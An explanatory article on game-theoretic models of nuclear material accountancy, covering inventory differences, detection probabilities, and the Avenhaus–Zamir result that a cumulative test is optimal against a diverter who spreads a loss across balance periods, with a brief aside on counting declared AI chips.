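# Inspection games over the timing of diversion across material balance periods

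## What do the diverter and the inspector each decide?

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a conflict between a party that has accepted a rule it may want to break and a party that checks whether it complies. Some of these games deal with declared stocks of dangerous or valuable material, such as plutonium, held by a plant operator or a state. The holder's staff count the stock at regular intervals and compare the count with the books. The interval between two counts is the material balance period. The diverter, the party that may remove part of the stock, decides whether to remove any and, if so, how much to take in each period. The inspector sees the gap between the books and the count for every period and decides which pattern of gaps justifies an alarm. Because counts contain errors, a gap does not prove a loss. A diverter can therefore hope that a small loss will pass for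 an error, while an inspector who reacts to every gap will accuse honest operators.

The same question arises for a state that declares its AI chips (the processors that train and run AI models), because an inspector would also compare recorded deliveries and disposals with a yearly count. If that comparison has a margin of error, the state must decide how many chips to remove each year, and the inspector must decide how large a shortfall to tolerate.

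### The material balance

Material in a closed area cannot simply disappear: either it is still there or it has left. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, derive the accounting method from this principle. Take the stock at the start of the period, add what came in and subtract what went out. The result is the book stock, the amount that ought to be present at the end. Subtract from it the amount that the stocktakers find, and what remains is the inventory difference:

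inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A positive difference is an apparent loss of material, and a negative difference is an apparent gain. Specialists in nuclear safeguards, the checks that states accept on their civil nuclear material, call the difference material unaccounted for, or MUF. Avenhaus and Frick (1974), in *Game Theoretical Treatment of Material Accountability Problems*, found the name imprecise because measurement errors alone can produce a difference when no material is missing.

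The following illustrative ledger covers two periods at a plant that handles about 400 kg of plutonium in each. No plutonium has been stolen.

| Kilograms of plutonium | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock, as counted | 120.0 | 127.0 |
| Receipts | 400.0 | 400.0 |
| Shipments | 390.0 | 395.0 |
| Book stock | 130.0 | 132.0 |
| Closing stock, as counted | 127.0 | 134.0 |
| Inventory difference | 3.0 | −2.0 |

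If the opening stock and the flows in this ledger are exactly right, 130 kg were present at the end of period 1 and the stocktakers measured 3 kg too little. Plutonium in a reprocessing plant is a solution or a powder, so they have to weigh it, sample it and work out its plutonium content, and some of it stays behind in pipes and vessels as "hold-up". Part of that hold-up is found only when a plant closes. ONR (2026), the British nuclear regulator, says this is one reason it inspected the accounts of Sellafield's Magnox reprocessing operations in November 2025. Reprocessing had ended, and the clean-out should recover material that the books had attributed to hold-up. The other reason was the plant's reported MUF.

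The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. According to its safeguards glossary, the difference should be zero in an area that holds only countable items, and any other value points to a problem such as a bookkeeping mistake. In an area that handles material in bulk, the agency expects a nonzero difference. The glossary lists the relative uncertainty expected when each type of plant closes its balance: 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for plutonium fabrication, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for a separate waste store. These values are based on operating experience from the 1970s. For 400 kg of plutonium, an uncertainty of 1% is 4 kg. That is half the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 8 kg, the approximate amount of plutonium from which it cannot exclude the making of a nuclear explosive.

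### Testing a single period

To decide whether a difference of 3 kg is suspicious, the inspector needs a model of the errors. The standard model treats the total error as normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the errors in the opening stock, the flows and the closing stock are independent, σ² is the sum of their variances. The inventory difference has mean zero if nothing is missing and mean M if the diverter has taken an amount M, with standard deviation σ in both cases.

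The inspector sets a threshold s and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds it. The false alarm probability α is the chance that an honest operator's difference lands above s, and fixing α fixes the threshold at s = σU(1−α). Here U is the inverse of Φ, the distribution function of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1; U(0.95), for instance, is about 1.645, because such a variable stays below 1.645 in 95% of cases. After a diversion of M the difference has to exceed the same threshold, and the chance that it does is the detection probability:

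1 − β = Φ(M/σ − U(1−α))

where β is the chance of a miss. Only two numbers matter, the false alarm probability and the ratio of the stolen amount to the measurement error.

In the illustrative plant σ is 4 kg. With α at 5% the threshold is 1.645 × 4, or about 6.6 kg, so the 3 kg in the ledger raises no alarm; an honest operator would show an apparent loss at least that large in 23% of periods. If the diverter takes one significant quantity, 8 kg, then M/σ = 2 and the detection probability is Φ(2 − 1.645) = Φ(0.355), about 64%. The diverter escapes notice a little more than one time in three. The same formula gives these values for other cases:

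| Amount taken relative to error (M/σ) | Detection, α = 1% | Detection, α = 5% | Detection, α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 26% | 39% |
| 2 | 37% | 64% | 76% |
| 3 | 75% | 91% | 96% |

A plant with twice the throughput and the same relative accuracy has a σ of 8 kg, so the theft of 8 kg moves up one row and its detection probability falls to 26% at α = 5%. The inspector can recover some of the lost detection probability by tolerating more false alarms, but this means accusing more innocent operators, and the statistics can't determine how many false accusations are acceptable.

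### Several periods

A series of balances differs from a repetition of this test because the closing stock of one period is also the opening stock of the next, so an error in that count enters two inventory differences with opposite signs. In the ledger, the count that was 3 kg too low produced an apparent loss in period 1. Period 2 then opened with 3 kg too little on the books, which pushed its difference towards an apparent gain. Its own closing count was 1 kg too low, so the difference was −2 kg rather than −3 kg. The two differences add up to 1 kg, and the error in the intermediate count cancels out.

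If all measurement errors are independent, the covariance of two adjacent differences, a measure of how their errors move together, is minus the error variance of the stocktaking they share. Suppose each stocktaking has an error variance of 4 kg² and each period's flows have one of 8 kg². Each difference then has a variance of 4 + 8 + 4 = 16 kg², which matches a σ of 4 kg, and adjacent differences have a covariance of −4 kg² and a correlation of −0.25. The covariance matrix Σ has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances off it. A scale that reads too high in every period would add a positive term to the covariance, so the negative sign depends on errors being independent from one measurement to the next.

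The correlation can be removed by opening each period with a weighted average of the book stock and the counted stock, with the larger weight on the more accurate figure. K. B. Stewart proposed this, and Avenhaus and Frick proved that inventory differences computed this way are uncorrelated. In the example, the book stock of 130 kg has an error variance of 12 and the count of 127 kg has one of 4, so the weights are a quarter and three quarters and the new period opens at 127.75 kg. But part of a loss in one period then also appears in the next. If a diverter takes 4 kg in period 1, the book stock is 4 kg too high, the average is 1 kg too high, and period 2 shows an expected loss of 1 kg even if the diverter takes nothing more. Avenhaus and Frick also cautioned that the best estimate of the stock is not necessarily the best one for finding missing material. The IAEA's accounts and the later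 model by Avenhaus and Zamir open the next period with the physical count itself.

The larger complication is that the same total M can be diverted in many ways over several periods. With one period and a given M, the inspector compares two hypotheses, that nothing is missing and that M is missing. With n periods, the diverter chooses a diversion plan m = (m1, ..., mn), the amounts removed in each period, and every plan that adds up to M is a separate hypothesis. A test that does well against one plan may do badly against another. The next table compares two rules for the illustrative plant over two periods, each with an overall false alarm probability of about 5%. Under the first rule, the inspector checks only period 1, using the 6.6 kg threshold. Under the second, the inspector raises an alarm if either period's difference exceeds 7.84 kg.

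| Diversion plan, in kg | Detection, period 1 alone | Detection, either period |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | 64% | 53% |
| (4, 4) | 26% | 32% |
| (0, 8) | 5% | 53% |

Looking at period 1 alone is the better rule if the diverter takes everything at once in that period. But a diverter who knows the inspector is using this rule will wait for period 2, and the detection probability will fall to 5%, the false alarm rate for honest operators. If the inspector used the other rule, a diverter who knew it would split the amount between the two periods.

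### From a test to a game

Ordinary statistics can't select among these plans because it assumes that the true state of affairs is fixed and doesn't depend on the test. Here the operator chooses that state, so Avenhaus and Zamir treat the operator as a second decision maker. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes the general inspection problem in the same way, as a hypothesis test that becomes a game once an inspectee can manipulate the data to conceal an illegal act.

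A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. The contest over detection is zero-sum if both sides take α and M as given, because the inspector wants the detection probability as high as possible and the diverter wants it as low as possible. Avenhaus and Frick started from a diverter who gains d from an undetected diversion, loses c from a detected one, and neither gains nor loses otherwise. The expected payoff from diverting is then dβ − c(1−β), which rises with β whatever the values of c and d. They therefore dropped both constants and used β alone as the diverter's payoff. This also avoided the need to agree on values for c and d, which had proved impossible.

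The game becomes non-zero-sum when the choice of α is part of it, meaning that the players' interests partly overlap. A false alarm embarrasses the inspector and disrupts an honest operator, so both would rather avoid one.

In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a zero-sum game, the inspector's equilibrium test also guarantees the highest possible minimum detection probability, whatever the diverter does. By this standard, the better of the two rules in the last table is the one that covers both periods, because its lowest detection probability in the table is 32%, compared with 5% for the other. Better rules than either may exist, and finding the best one requires solving for the diverter's best plan at the same time.

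Sometimes no pair of definite choices is stable, and the players have to choose at random with set probabilities, which is called a mixed strategy. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, explains the idea with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If nobody checks, passengers stop paying; if they stop paying, checks become profitable; if checks are frequent, passengers pay and the checks no longer cover their cost. Suppose, for illustration, that the fare is €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs €1.50. In equilibrium the inspector checks each passenger with probability 3/60, or 5%, so the expected fine equals the fare, and 2.5% of passengers ride without paying, so the expected income from a check equals its cost. Neither side can then gain by changing its behavior. The example also shows that an equilibrium can include some cheating, which is awkward when the rule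 is an arms control treaty.

### Origins of the models

Inspection games began with arms control. According to Avenhaus, the first serious attempts were studies that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned in the early 1960s. At the RAND Corporation, Dresher (1962) studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic signals that might reveal a secret nuclear test, in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. In *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) date this phase from 1961 to 1968 and say it emphasized game theory and gave less attention to measurement error. After the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in 1968, models up to about 1985 had to combine game theory with statistics because the treaty's verification relies on material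 balances.

Much of this work came from the nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe in West Germany. Höpfinger (1969) presented a zero-sum game for a single balance to an IAEA panel in Vienna, in *Criteria for Action Levels for Inspection Based on a Game Theoretical Model*. The operator chooses what share of the plant's input to divert, and the inspector chooses how large a discrepancy should lead to a search of the plant. Höpfinger calculated examples for a reprocessing plant that takes in about 100 kg of plutonium every half-year. The operator's fixed loss on discovery covered both the penalty and the idle plant. Increasing this loss a hundredfold lowered the most profitable diversion only from 4.7% to 4.3% of the input, while cutting the measurement error to about a seventh lowered it from 4.6% to 0.7%. The difference arose in large part because Höpfinger required that false alarms practically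 never happen. This tied the inspector's threshold to the measurement error, and the diverter's best choice was to take roughly three quarters of what the threshold allowed.

In January 1974, Avenhaus and Frick extended the problem to a sequence of periods. They fixed the total amount diverted, M, and the overall false alarm probability, which had a ceiling for political reasons. The diverter decides how to divide M among the periods, and the inspector decides how to divide the permitted false alarm probability among the periods' tests.

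## How should a fixed total be spread across periods?

In their 1974 model, Avenhaus and Frick gave the inspector a separate test for each period. Avenhaus and Zamir instead let the inspector use any test on the whole record of n inventory differences, provided that its false alarm probability is at most α. The diverter chooses a diversion plan m of nonnegative amounts that add up to M. The payoff is again the detection probability.

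Both players commit to a strategy at the start. The diverter cannot change the plan after seeing the early differences. The inspector decides whether to raise an alarm only after the last period, and the model gives early detection no value. Avenhaus (1982) defends the late decision in *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods*, arguing that nobody would stop a plant just because one period's difference was significant. A total smaller than the critical amount M is worthless to the diverter and a larger one brings no further benefit, so a diverter who acts at all takes exactly M. The differences are jointly normal with a known covariance matrix Σ. Their means are zero for an honest operator and m1, ..., mn for a diverter.

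### The solution

Let S be the sum of all n inventory differences and V its variance. V equals the sum of all the entries of Σ, which the literature writes as 1′Σ1, where 1 is a column of n ones and 1′ is the same ones in a row. The product Σ1 is the column of Σ's row sums. The game has this solution:

- Inspector: raise an alarm if S > √(1′Σ1) · U(1−α)
- Diverter: m = M · Σ1 / (1′Σ1)
- Detection probability: Φ(M/√(1′Σ1) − U(1−α))

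The inspector's rule is the cumulative test. The diverter's share for each period is that period's row sum divided by the total of all row sums. Avenhaus and Zamir take the theorem from a 1986 book by Avenhaus, but the 1982 report contains a full proof and credits the result to 1981 work by Avenhaus and Jaech and by Zerrweck.

The detection probability has the same form as for a single period, with √V in place of σ. This is because the intermediate stocktakings cancel in the sum, as they did in the two-period ledger:

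S = first opening stock + all receipts − all shipments − last closing stock

The inspector would calculate the same number without any stocktakings between the first and the last. The inspector also doesn't need to know M, since the threshold depends only on V and α.

In the illustrative two-period plant, each difference had a variance of 16 kg² and the covariance was −4 kg². V is therefore 16 + 16 − 4 − 4 = 24 kg², and the threshold is 1.645 × 4.90, or about 8.06 kg. The inspector detects a theft of 8 kg about 50% of the time, whether the diverter takes it in period 1, in period 2 or half in each. The rule that checked each period separately detected a theft in a single period slightly more often, 53% of the time, but an even split only 32% of the time. An even split is also the diverter's optimal plan here, because both row sums are 12. The cumulative test is clearly better than that rule,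 although the detection probability it guarantees is still only about 50%.

### Why neither player can do better

However the diverter spreads a total loss of M, the sum S has mean M and variance V. The cumulative test therefore detects every such plan with the same probability, Φ(M/√V − U(1−α)). By using this test, the inspector can guarantee that probability of detection.

It remains to show that the diverter can hold the inspector down to this value, which follows from a result that Neyman and Pearson published in 1933. Suppose the inspector knows the diverter's plan. Let f0(x) be the probability density of a record x = (x1, ..., xn) if the operator is honest, and f1(x) its density if the diverter has carried out the plan. Raising an alarm at x adds f0(x) to the false alarm probability and f1(x) to the detection probability. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test raises an alarm at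 the records with the highest ratio f1(x)/f0(x), down to the point where the false alarm probability reaches α. Any other test with the same α replaces some of these records with others that have a lower ratio, and so detects less. In the proof that Avenhaus gives, a multiplier λ weights false alarms against detection, and the inspector raises an alarm exactly where f1(x) − λf0(x) is positive.

For normal errors the logarithm of the ratio is

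ln(f1(x)/f0(x)) = m′Σ⁻¹x − ½ m′Σ⁻¹m

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. Only the first term depends on the record. The best test against a known plan m is thus a weighted sum of the differences, with the weights in Σ⁻¹m, and its detection probability is Φ(√(m′Σ⁻¹m) − U(1−α)). If m is the optimal plan, M·Σ1/V, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ cancels Σ and leaves the same weight, M/V, for every period. A sum with equal weights is the cumulative test. Its detection probability is again Φ(M/√V − U(1−α)), because m′Σ⁻¹m is now M²/V. The inspector can't do better against this plan with any test, and the diverter can't do better against this test with any plan, so the pair is an equilibrium.

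Avenhaus finds the plan by minimizing m′Σ⁻¹m over all plans with total M. The minimum also follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

M² = (1′m)² ≤ (1′Σ1)(m′Σ⁻¹m)

The two sides are equal only if m is proportional to Σ1. An inspector who learned of any other plan could switch to a test that detects it with a probability above the equilibrium value. This plan is therefore the diverter's best, even though the cumulative test detects all plans equally often.

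The diverter's share for period i is also the slope from regressing that period's difference on the total S, because the row sum for period i is the covariance between the two. Among honest operators' records whose errors happen to add up to M, the average difference in period i equals the amount that the optimal plan removes in that period. Once the inspector knows S, the split across periods has the same distribution for an honest operator and for a diverter who follows this plan, so the inspector loses nothing by ignoring the split.

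Avenhaus proves that the best test and its detection probability stay the same if the inspector replaces the differences with weighted combinations from which the originals can be recovered. Using Stewart's weighted opening stocks is one such replacement, so it can't raise the detection probability the inspector can guarantee.

### Where the loss goes

If all measurement errors are independent, the row sums have a simple form. Write s0, s1, ..., sn for the error variances of the successive stocktakings and fi for that of the flows in period i. The difference in period i then has a variance of s(i−1) + fi + si and covariances of −s(i−1) and −si with its two neighbors. In a period in the middle of the record, these negative terms cancel both stock variances and leave the flow variance fi. The first period has no predecessor, so s0 remains, and the last has no successor, so sn remains:

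- First period: s0 + f1
- Each middle period: fi
- Last period: fn + sn

The row sums add up to V = s0 + f1 + ... + fn + sn. None of them is negative, which matters because the minimization behind the formula does not itself rule out negative removals.

Take an illustrative plant with four periods, in which every stocktaking has an error variance of 4 kg² and the flows of every period have one of 1 kg². The diverter wants 10 kg and α is 5%. The covariance matrix and the resulting plan are:

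| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Row sum | Share | Removed (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5/12 | 4.17 |
| 2 | −4 | 9 | −4 | 0 | 1 | 1/12 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0 | −4 | 9 | −4 | 1 | 1/12 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 9 | 5 | 5/12 | 4.17 |

V is 12, so the threshold for the sum is 1.645 × 3.46, or about 5.7 kg. The detection probability is Φ(10/3.46 − 1.645) = Φ(1.24), about 89%.

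The diverter takes most of the loss in the first and last periods, even though all four differences have the same variance, 9. Most of the error in the middle periods comes from stocktakings. This error hides a loss only temporarily, because it appears with opposite signs in neighboring periods and an inspector who compares them can recognize it. The errors in the first opening stock and the last closing stock appear only once in the record, so the inspector cannot recognize them this way. If the flows were exact, the diverter would take half of M in the first period, half in the last and nothing in between.

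Comparing the cumulative test with two others shows what the plan protects the diverter from. One weights the periods 9:13:13:9, which is best against an equal spread of 2.5 kg per period. The other uses the best weights against a single removal of 10 kg in period 2. Each test has a false alarm probability of 5%.

| Diversion plan | Cumulative test | Test for an equal spread | Test for a removal in period 2 |
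|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal: 4.17, 0.83, 0.83, 4.17 | 89% | 86% | 59% |
| Equal: 2.5 in each period | 89% | 92% | 81% |
| All 10 kg in period 2 | 89% | 98% | 99.8% |
| All 10 kg in period 4 | 89% | 81% | 29% |

An inspector who knew the diverter would spread the loss equally could raise the detection probability from 89% to 92%, and one who knew the whole loss would fall in period 2 could raise it to 99.8%. The gain comes from the intermediate stocktakings. A removal in period 2 shows up only in that period's difference, while errors in the counts before and after it also appear in the differences for periods 1 and 3. Adding part of those two differences to period 2's cancels some of the error. Checking period 2 alone would detect the removal about 95% of the time.

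A diverter could exploit a weakness in each specialized test. The best reply to the test for an equal spread is to take everything in the outer periods, which lowers the detection probability to 81%. For the period 2 test, the detection probability drops to 29% if the diverter waits until period 4. Jaech worked out the weights for an equal spread in the 1970s, also aiming to estimate the total loss without bias. Stewart and Wincek pointed out that this was a method for finding constant losses, and Avenhaus agreed with them that it was of doubtful value against deliberate diversion. A plant operator wants to know how much material the process loses, but an inspector has to detect a loss that someone has arranged to escape the test.

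### The case against ignoring intermediate stocktakings

An inspector who has paid for three intermediate stocktakings may well object to the cumulative test, which makes no use of them. The table shows that ignoring them makes an abrupt loss harder to detect. If 10 kg is removed in period 2, the cumulative test misses it about 11% of the time, compared with about 0.25% for the specialized test.

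Past errors can also hide a late loss. Suppose that in the same plant the first three differences contain no diversion but add up to −6 kg, an apparent gain. An honest operator would show a gain at least this large about 3.5% of the time. If the diverter then takes 10 kg in period 4, the cumulative test has only about a 57% chance of detecting it. A test that predicts the fourth difference from the first three and uses only the deviation from that prediction would have a 98.7% chance of detecting the removal, whatever the earlier errors.

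Pike, Woods and Rose raised this objection in 1980 on the basis of extensive numerical studies, which Avenhaus summarizes. They compared the cumulative test with a procedure that E. S. Page published in 1954 for detecting a shift in a series of measurements. In Page's test, the inspector subtracts a fixed reference amount from each difference, adds up the results, and restarts from zero whenever the running sum becomes negative. A long run of harmless values therefore can't build up a negative sum that would hide a later diversion. Pike, Woods and Rose thought Page's test was likely to react quickly to a constant loss that began after a long period without loss, while the cumulative test might miss it because it keeps adding all the old values. *A Statistic Sensitive to Deviations from the Zero-Loss Condition in a Sequence* takes a similar approach, using the deviations of the inventory differences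 from their predicted values. In simulations of the chemical separation process in a reference reprocessing plant, its test had a rather high probability of detecting both abrupt and protracted losses that followed a period without loss.

These comparisons choose the loss pattern first and then look for a good test, but a diverter chooses the pattern after considering the test. The procedure that has a 98.7% chance of detecting a 10 kg removal in period 4 would have only a 14% chance if the diverter took the 10 kg in period 1. More generally, the Neyman–Pearson step of the proof shows that any test with the same α that differs materially from the cumulative test must detect the optimal plan less than 89% of the time. A test that gives better protection against an abrupt or late loss is therefore worse at detecting the optimal plan, and a diverter who knows the test can exploit this. Shipley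 reached the same recommendation in 1980 using a test that compared the hypothesis of no diversion with whichever loss pattern best fitted the record, without assuming a plan in advance. In numerical calculations for two periods with independent errors, leaving out the intermediate stocktaking was better.

One compromise is to test the running total after every period, not only at the end. Avenhaus analyzed this for two periods. Whatever the two thresholds are, the diverter does best by taking nothing in period 1, because a removal in period 1 raises both totals, while one in period 2 raises only the second. The inspector should then assign the whole permitted false alarm probability to the final total, which is equivalent to using the cumulative test. Avenhaus couldn't prove this last step for all parameter values but found it true in every case examined.

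This defense of the cumulative test assumes that the diverter is free to divide the loss. Some diverters may have to take everything at once, for instance because they have access to the material only once. Avenhaus considered a diverter who takes all of M in a single period and chooses the period at random. If the inspector may use only weighted sums of the differences, the cumulative test is still the solution, and the probability of choosing each period equals its share in the spread plan. The proof relies on a first-order condition for the inspector's weights. If the inspector may use any test, no explicit solution is available, and Horsch's 1982 simulations showed that the best probabilities generally differ from those shares and depend on α.

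In the four-period plant, an inspector who was sure that the diverter had to act in a single period could improve on the 89% detection probability. One way is to run four tests, each with the best weights for a removal in a different period, and each with a false alarm probability of 1.25%. The overall false alarm probability is then at most 5%, and together the tests detect a removal of 10 kg with a probability of at least about 95%, whichever period the diverter chooses. However, they must do worse than the cumulative test against a diverter who can follow the 5 : 1 : 1 : 5 plan. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on the inspector's beliefs about the diverter's opportunities, which cannot be derived from the theorem.

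The guarantee also assumes that the inspector knows the statistics of the measurement errors. The cumulative test requires only V, the variance of a single sum, whereas the specialized tests require the whole covariance matrix. The cumulative test is therefore less sensitive to mistakes in the correlations between periods, but a mistake in V still affects it directly. Suppose that the flow measurements in the illustrative plant also have an error common to all four periods, with a variance of 0.25 kg². This error adds up across the periods instead of canceling, so it contributes 4² × 0.25 = 4 kg², raising V from 12 to 16 kg². The detection probability falls to about 80%, and the optimal shares become 6 : 2 : 2 : 6. An inspector who overlooked the common error and kept the threshold at 5.7 kg would accuse about 7.7% of honest operators instead of 5%.

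*Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (Burr and Hamada, 2013) compared a once-a-year cumulative test with more frequent tests over one-year and two-year periods, accounting for systematic errors and for uncertainty in the estimated covariance matrix, Σ. Burr and Hamada (2014) removed the correlation from the differences, which requires an estimate of Σ, and then applied a test based on running sums.

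In *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*, Burr, Hamada and colleagues (2015) tried to combine the advantages of single-period and cumulative tests. Tests of one period at a time are less likely to detect a loss when the diverter spreads it over several periods. The cumulative test removes this weakness but is poor at detecting abrupt losses, which they also wanted to detect. Large reprocessing plants close a balance about every 10 to 30 days, and their instruments supply other data much more often. Burr and colleagues proposed evaluating these data every day or every ten days but deciding on an alarm only once a year, when many plants partly shut down and clean out their equipment and most of the material is in a form that is easier to measure.

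Avenhaus concluded in 1982 that the problem was solved if the only objective was to detect the loss of a given amount within a given time. Politicians, safeguards authorities and plant operators would have to decide whether this was the right objective, and specify which patterns of diversion they wanted to guard against and how important early detection was to them.

### An alarm after the first of two periods

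Avenhaus and Zamir also analyzed a two-period game in which the inspector may raise an alarm after period 1, rather than having to wait until the end of the record as in the games so far. The diverter takes an amount m in period 1, both players see the first difference x1, and the inspector either ends the game with an alarm or lets it continue. If it continues, the diverter takes the remaining M − m, both see x2, and the inspector decides again. Avenhaus and Zamir assumed that an alarm causes each player a fixed loss, regardless of how much is missing, that the diverter can't abandon the plan after seeing x1, and, as before, that early detection has no value.

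In the equilibrium, the inspector never raises an early alarm. After period 2, the inspector raises an alarm if x2 exceeds C − x1, where C is a constant, which is equivalent to the cumulative test x1 + x2 > C. A large first difference lowers the threshold for the second, perhaps so far that an alarm becomes almost certain, but the inspector still waits for x2. The inspector loses nothing by waiting, and the second difference may show that the first was a stocktaking error. Avenhaus and Zamir prove that the inspector's expected payoff rises with the threshold for the first period, however high that threshold already is. The players' payoffs determine C, instead of a prescribed α.

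The diverter's share for period 1 is the same as in the game without an early alarm:

m/M = (σ1² + ρσ1σ2) / (σ1² + 2ρσ1σ2 + σ2²)

where σ1 and σ2 are the standard deviations of the two differences and ρ is their correlation. If σ1 and σ2 are equal, the share is one half for any ρ. The game also has a trivial equilibrium, in which the diverter always diverts and the inspector always raises an alarm. Apart from that, the cumulative equilibrium is the only one if ρ is negative or zero and greater than both −σ1/σ2 and −σ2/σ1.

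Outside this range the solution changes. For example, if σ1 = 1 kg, σ2 = 4 kg and ρ = −0.5, then ρ is below −σ1/σ2 = −0.25. The covariance is −2, the row sums are −1 and 14, and V is 13. The formula would have the diverter remove −M/13 in period 1, which means adding material to the stock. The model doesn't allow this, so the diverter's best choice is to take everything in period 2. A removal in period 1 would stand out because the first difference is so precise. The inspector's best test against this plan raises an alarm if x2 + 2x1 is too large. Because the test counts the first difference double, moving part of the loss to period 1 would only raise the chance of detection. For M = 8 kg and α = 5%, this test has a detection probability of about 75%, compared with 72% for the cumulative test. If ρ is instead below −σ2/σ1, the diverter takes everything in period 1.

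Avenhaus and Zamir describe these solutions as equilibria additional to the cumulative one. Zamir (1991) had stated that the two-period game has a unique equilibrium, which contains the cumulative test except under some extreme covariances. The example supports the 1991 statement, because the cumulative test is the inspector's best reply only to a plan proportional to the row sums, and here such a plan would require a negative removal.

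Correlations this extreme can arise only if different measurement errors are related. If the errors are independent, the size of the covariance equals the error variance of the shared stocktaking, which is also a component of both σ1² and σ2², so it cannot exceed either. In the example, the shared stocktaking would need an error variance of 2 kg², but the whole variance of the first difference is only 1 kg².

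For more than two periods, Avenhaus and Zamir conjectured that the inspector would again wait until the end and test the sum. The general theorem supports this conjecture. If the payoffs depend only on whether an alarm occurs, and the diverter can't react to the record, then a rule that allows early alarms is just another test on the full record. The cumulative test is the best such test against the optimal plan, so allowing early alarms can't improve on it.

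## How do the number of periods and the length of the record affect detection?

The cumulative test gives one result for the whole record and doesn't show when a loss occurred. An inspector who tests each period separately can tell when the loss occurred and sees a suspicious balance as soon as it closes. But each additional test could also falsely accuse an honest operator, so each test needs a lower false alarm probability to keep the overall probability at α.

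### Sharing the false alarm budget

If n tests are independent and test i has false alarm probability αi, an honest operator passes all of them with probability (1 − α1)(1 − α2)...(1 − αn). This product must equal 1 − α, where α is the overall false alarm probability. If α is 5% and twelve monthly tests have equal false alarm probabilities, each probability is about 0.43%. Avenhaus and Frick made their tests independent by using Stewart's weighted average of the book stock and the counted stock as the starting stock for each period.

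For dependent tests the product rule fails, but the overall false alarm probability α still cannot exceed the sum of the individual false alarm probabilities. An inspector can therefore always control α, although relying on this limit gives up some detection probability. Experts overstated the problem when, according to Avenhaus, they dismissed "batteries" of tests, each designed for a different diversion plan, because they thought nobody could control α.

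Equal shares are not always best. Suppose the stocktakings are exact, so that the inventory differences are independent, and let σi be the standard deviation in period i. In equilibrium, the quantity

σi · (1 − αi) · exp(½U(1−αi)²)

has the same value in every period. Two conditions lead to this result. The inspector shifts false alarm probability between the tests until no further shift reduces the chance of a miss, and the diverter shifts material between the periods until no further shift increases it. When the two conditions are combined, M drops out, so the inspector can set all the thresholds without knowing how much the diverter wants.

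Suppose there are two periods with standard deviations of 2 kg and 4 kg, and the overall false alarm probability α is 5%. The test in the more accurate period gets a false alarm probability of about 1.6% and the other gets about 3.5%, so the thresholds are 4.3 kg and 7.3 kg. The less accurate period gets the larger share because the diverter takes more there. This split does not depend on the total amount diverted, M, but Avenhaus found that it does if the diverter has to take everything in one randomly chosen period.

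### One balance a year or several

In November 1974, Avenhaus and Frick asked how many balances an inspector should close in a year if each has its own test. They kept the assumptions of their January paper, including independent measurement errors, and added that the total error variance of the year's flow measurements doesn't depend on the number of stocktakings. Under these assumptions, one period gives a higher detection probability than any larger number.

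Their proof compares the two schemes under a single diversion plan. When M is zero, both fail to raise an alarm with probability 1 − α. As M grows, the logarithm of the miss probability falls faster for the single yearly test than for the n separate tests, so the yearly test misses less often for every positive M. A better plan for the diverter against the separate tests, if one exists, would only widen the gap. In terms of amounts removed, the plan in the proof is proportional to the row sums of Σ, which later turned out to be the diverter's optimum against any test.

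The general theorem on the cumulative test gives a shorter proof. A set of n separate tests is one rule for judging the whole record, and no rule with the same α is more likely to detect the row-sum plan than a test on the sum of the inventory differences. The inventory difference from a single yearly balance equals that sum.

Avenhaus and Frick illustrated the effect with data they described as realistic. Each stocktaking had an error variance of only 0.013 kg², while the year's flows had one of 63.26 kg². Nearly all the uncertainty therefore came from the flows, and the yearly standard deviation σ was about 8 kg. They considered diversions of 28, 32 and 40 kg with false alarm probabilities of 10%, 5% and 1%. If the tiny stocktaking error is ignored and the periods are equally long, both players divide their totals evenly and the detection probability is

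1 − [Φ(U((1−α)^(1/n)) − M/(σ√n))]ⁿ

For their plant, this formula gives the following values:

| Periods per year | M = 28 kg, α = 10% | M = 32 kg, α = 5% | M = 40 kg, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| 4 | 89% | 88% | 86% |
| 12 | 66% | 59% | 43% |

In the middle column, a monthly difference has a standard deviation of 2.3 kg. Each test gets only a small share of the false alarm budget, so its threshold is 6.0 kg. The diverter takes 2.7 kg a month and has about a 7% chance of setting off any one test. Testing each month separately doesn't combine weak evidence across months. A plant that showed an apparent loss of 5 kg every month would pass all twelve tests, even though the losses would total 60 kg, more than seven times the yearly standard deviation.

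Avenhaus and Frick proved that every additional period lowers the detection probability when stocktakings are exact and the flow error is divided equally. They could not prove this in general, but their numerical calculations suggested it. They also showed that if every stocktaking has the same nonzero error, the detection probability falls towards α, the probability of a false alarm when the operator is honest, as the number of periods increases without limit.

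An inspector can ignore surplus data, so collecting more can't reduce the best test's chance of detecting a diversion, provided that it doesn't make the other measurements worse. An inspector who closes twelve monthly balances and adds up the differences has the same 99.1% chance of detecting 32 kg as one who closes a single yearly balance. The loss of detection comes from testing each month separately.

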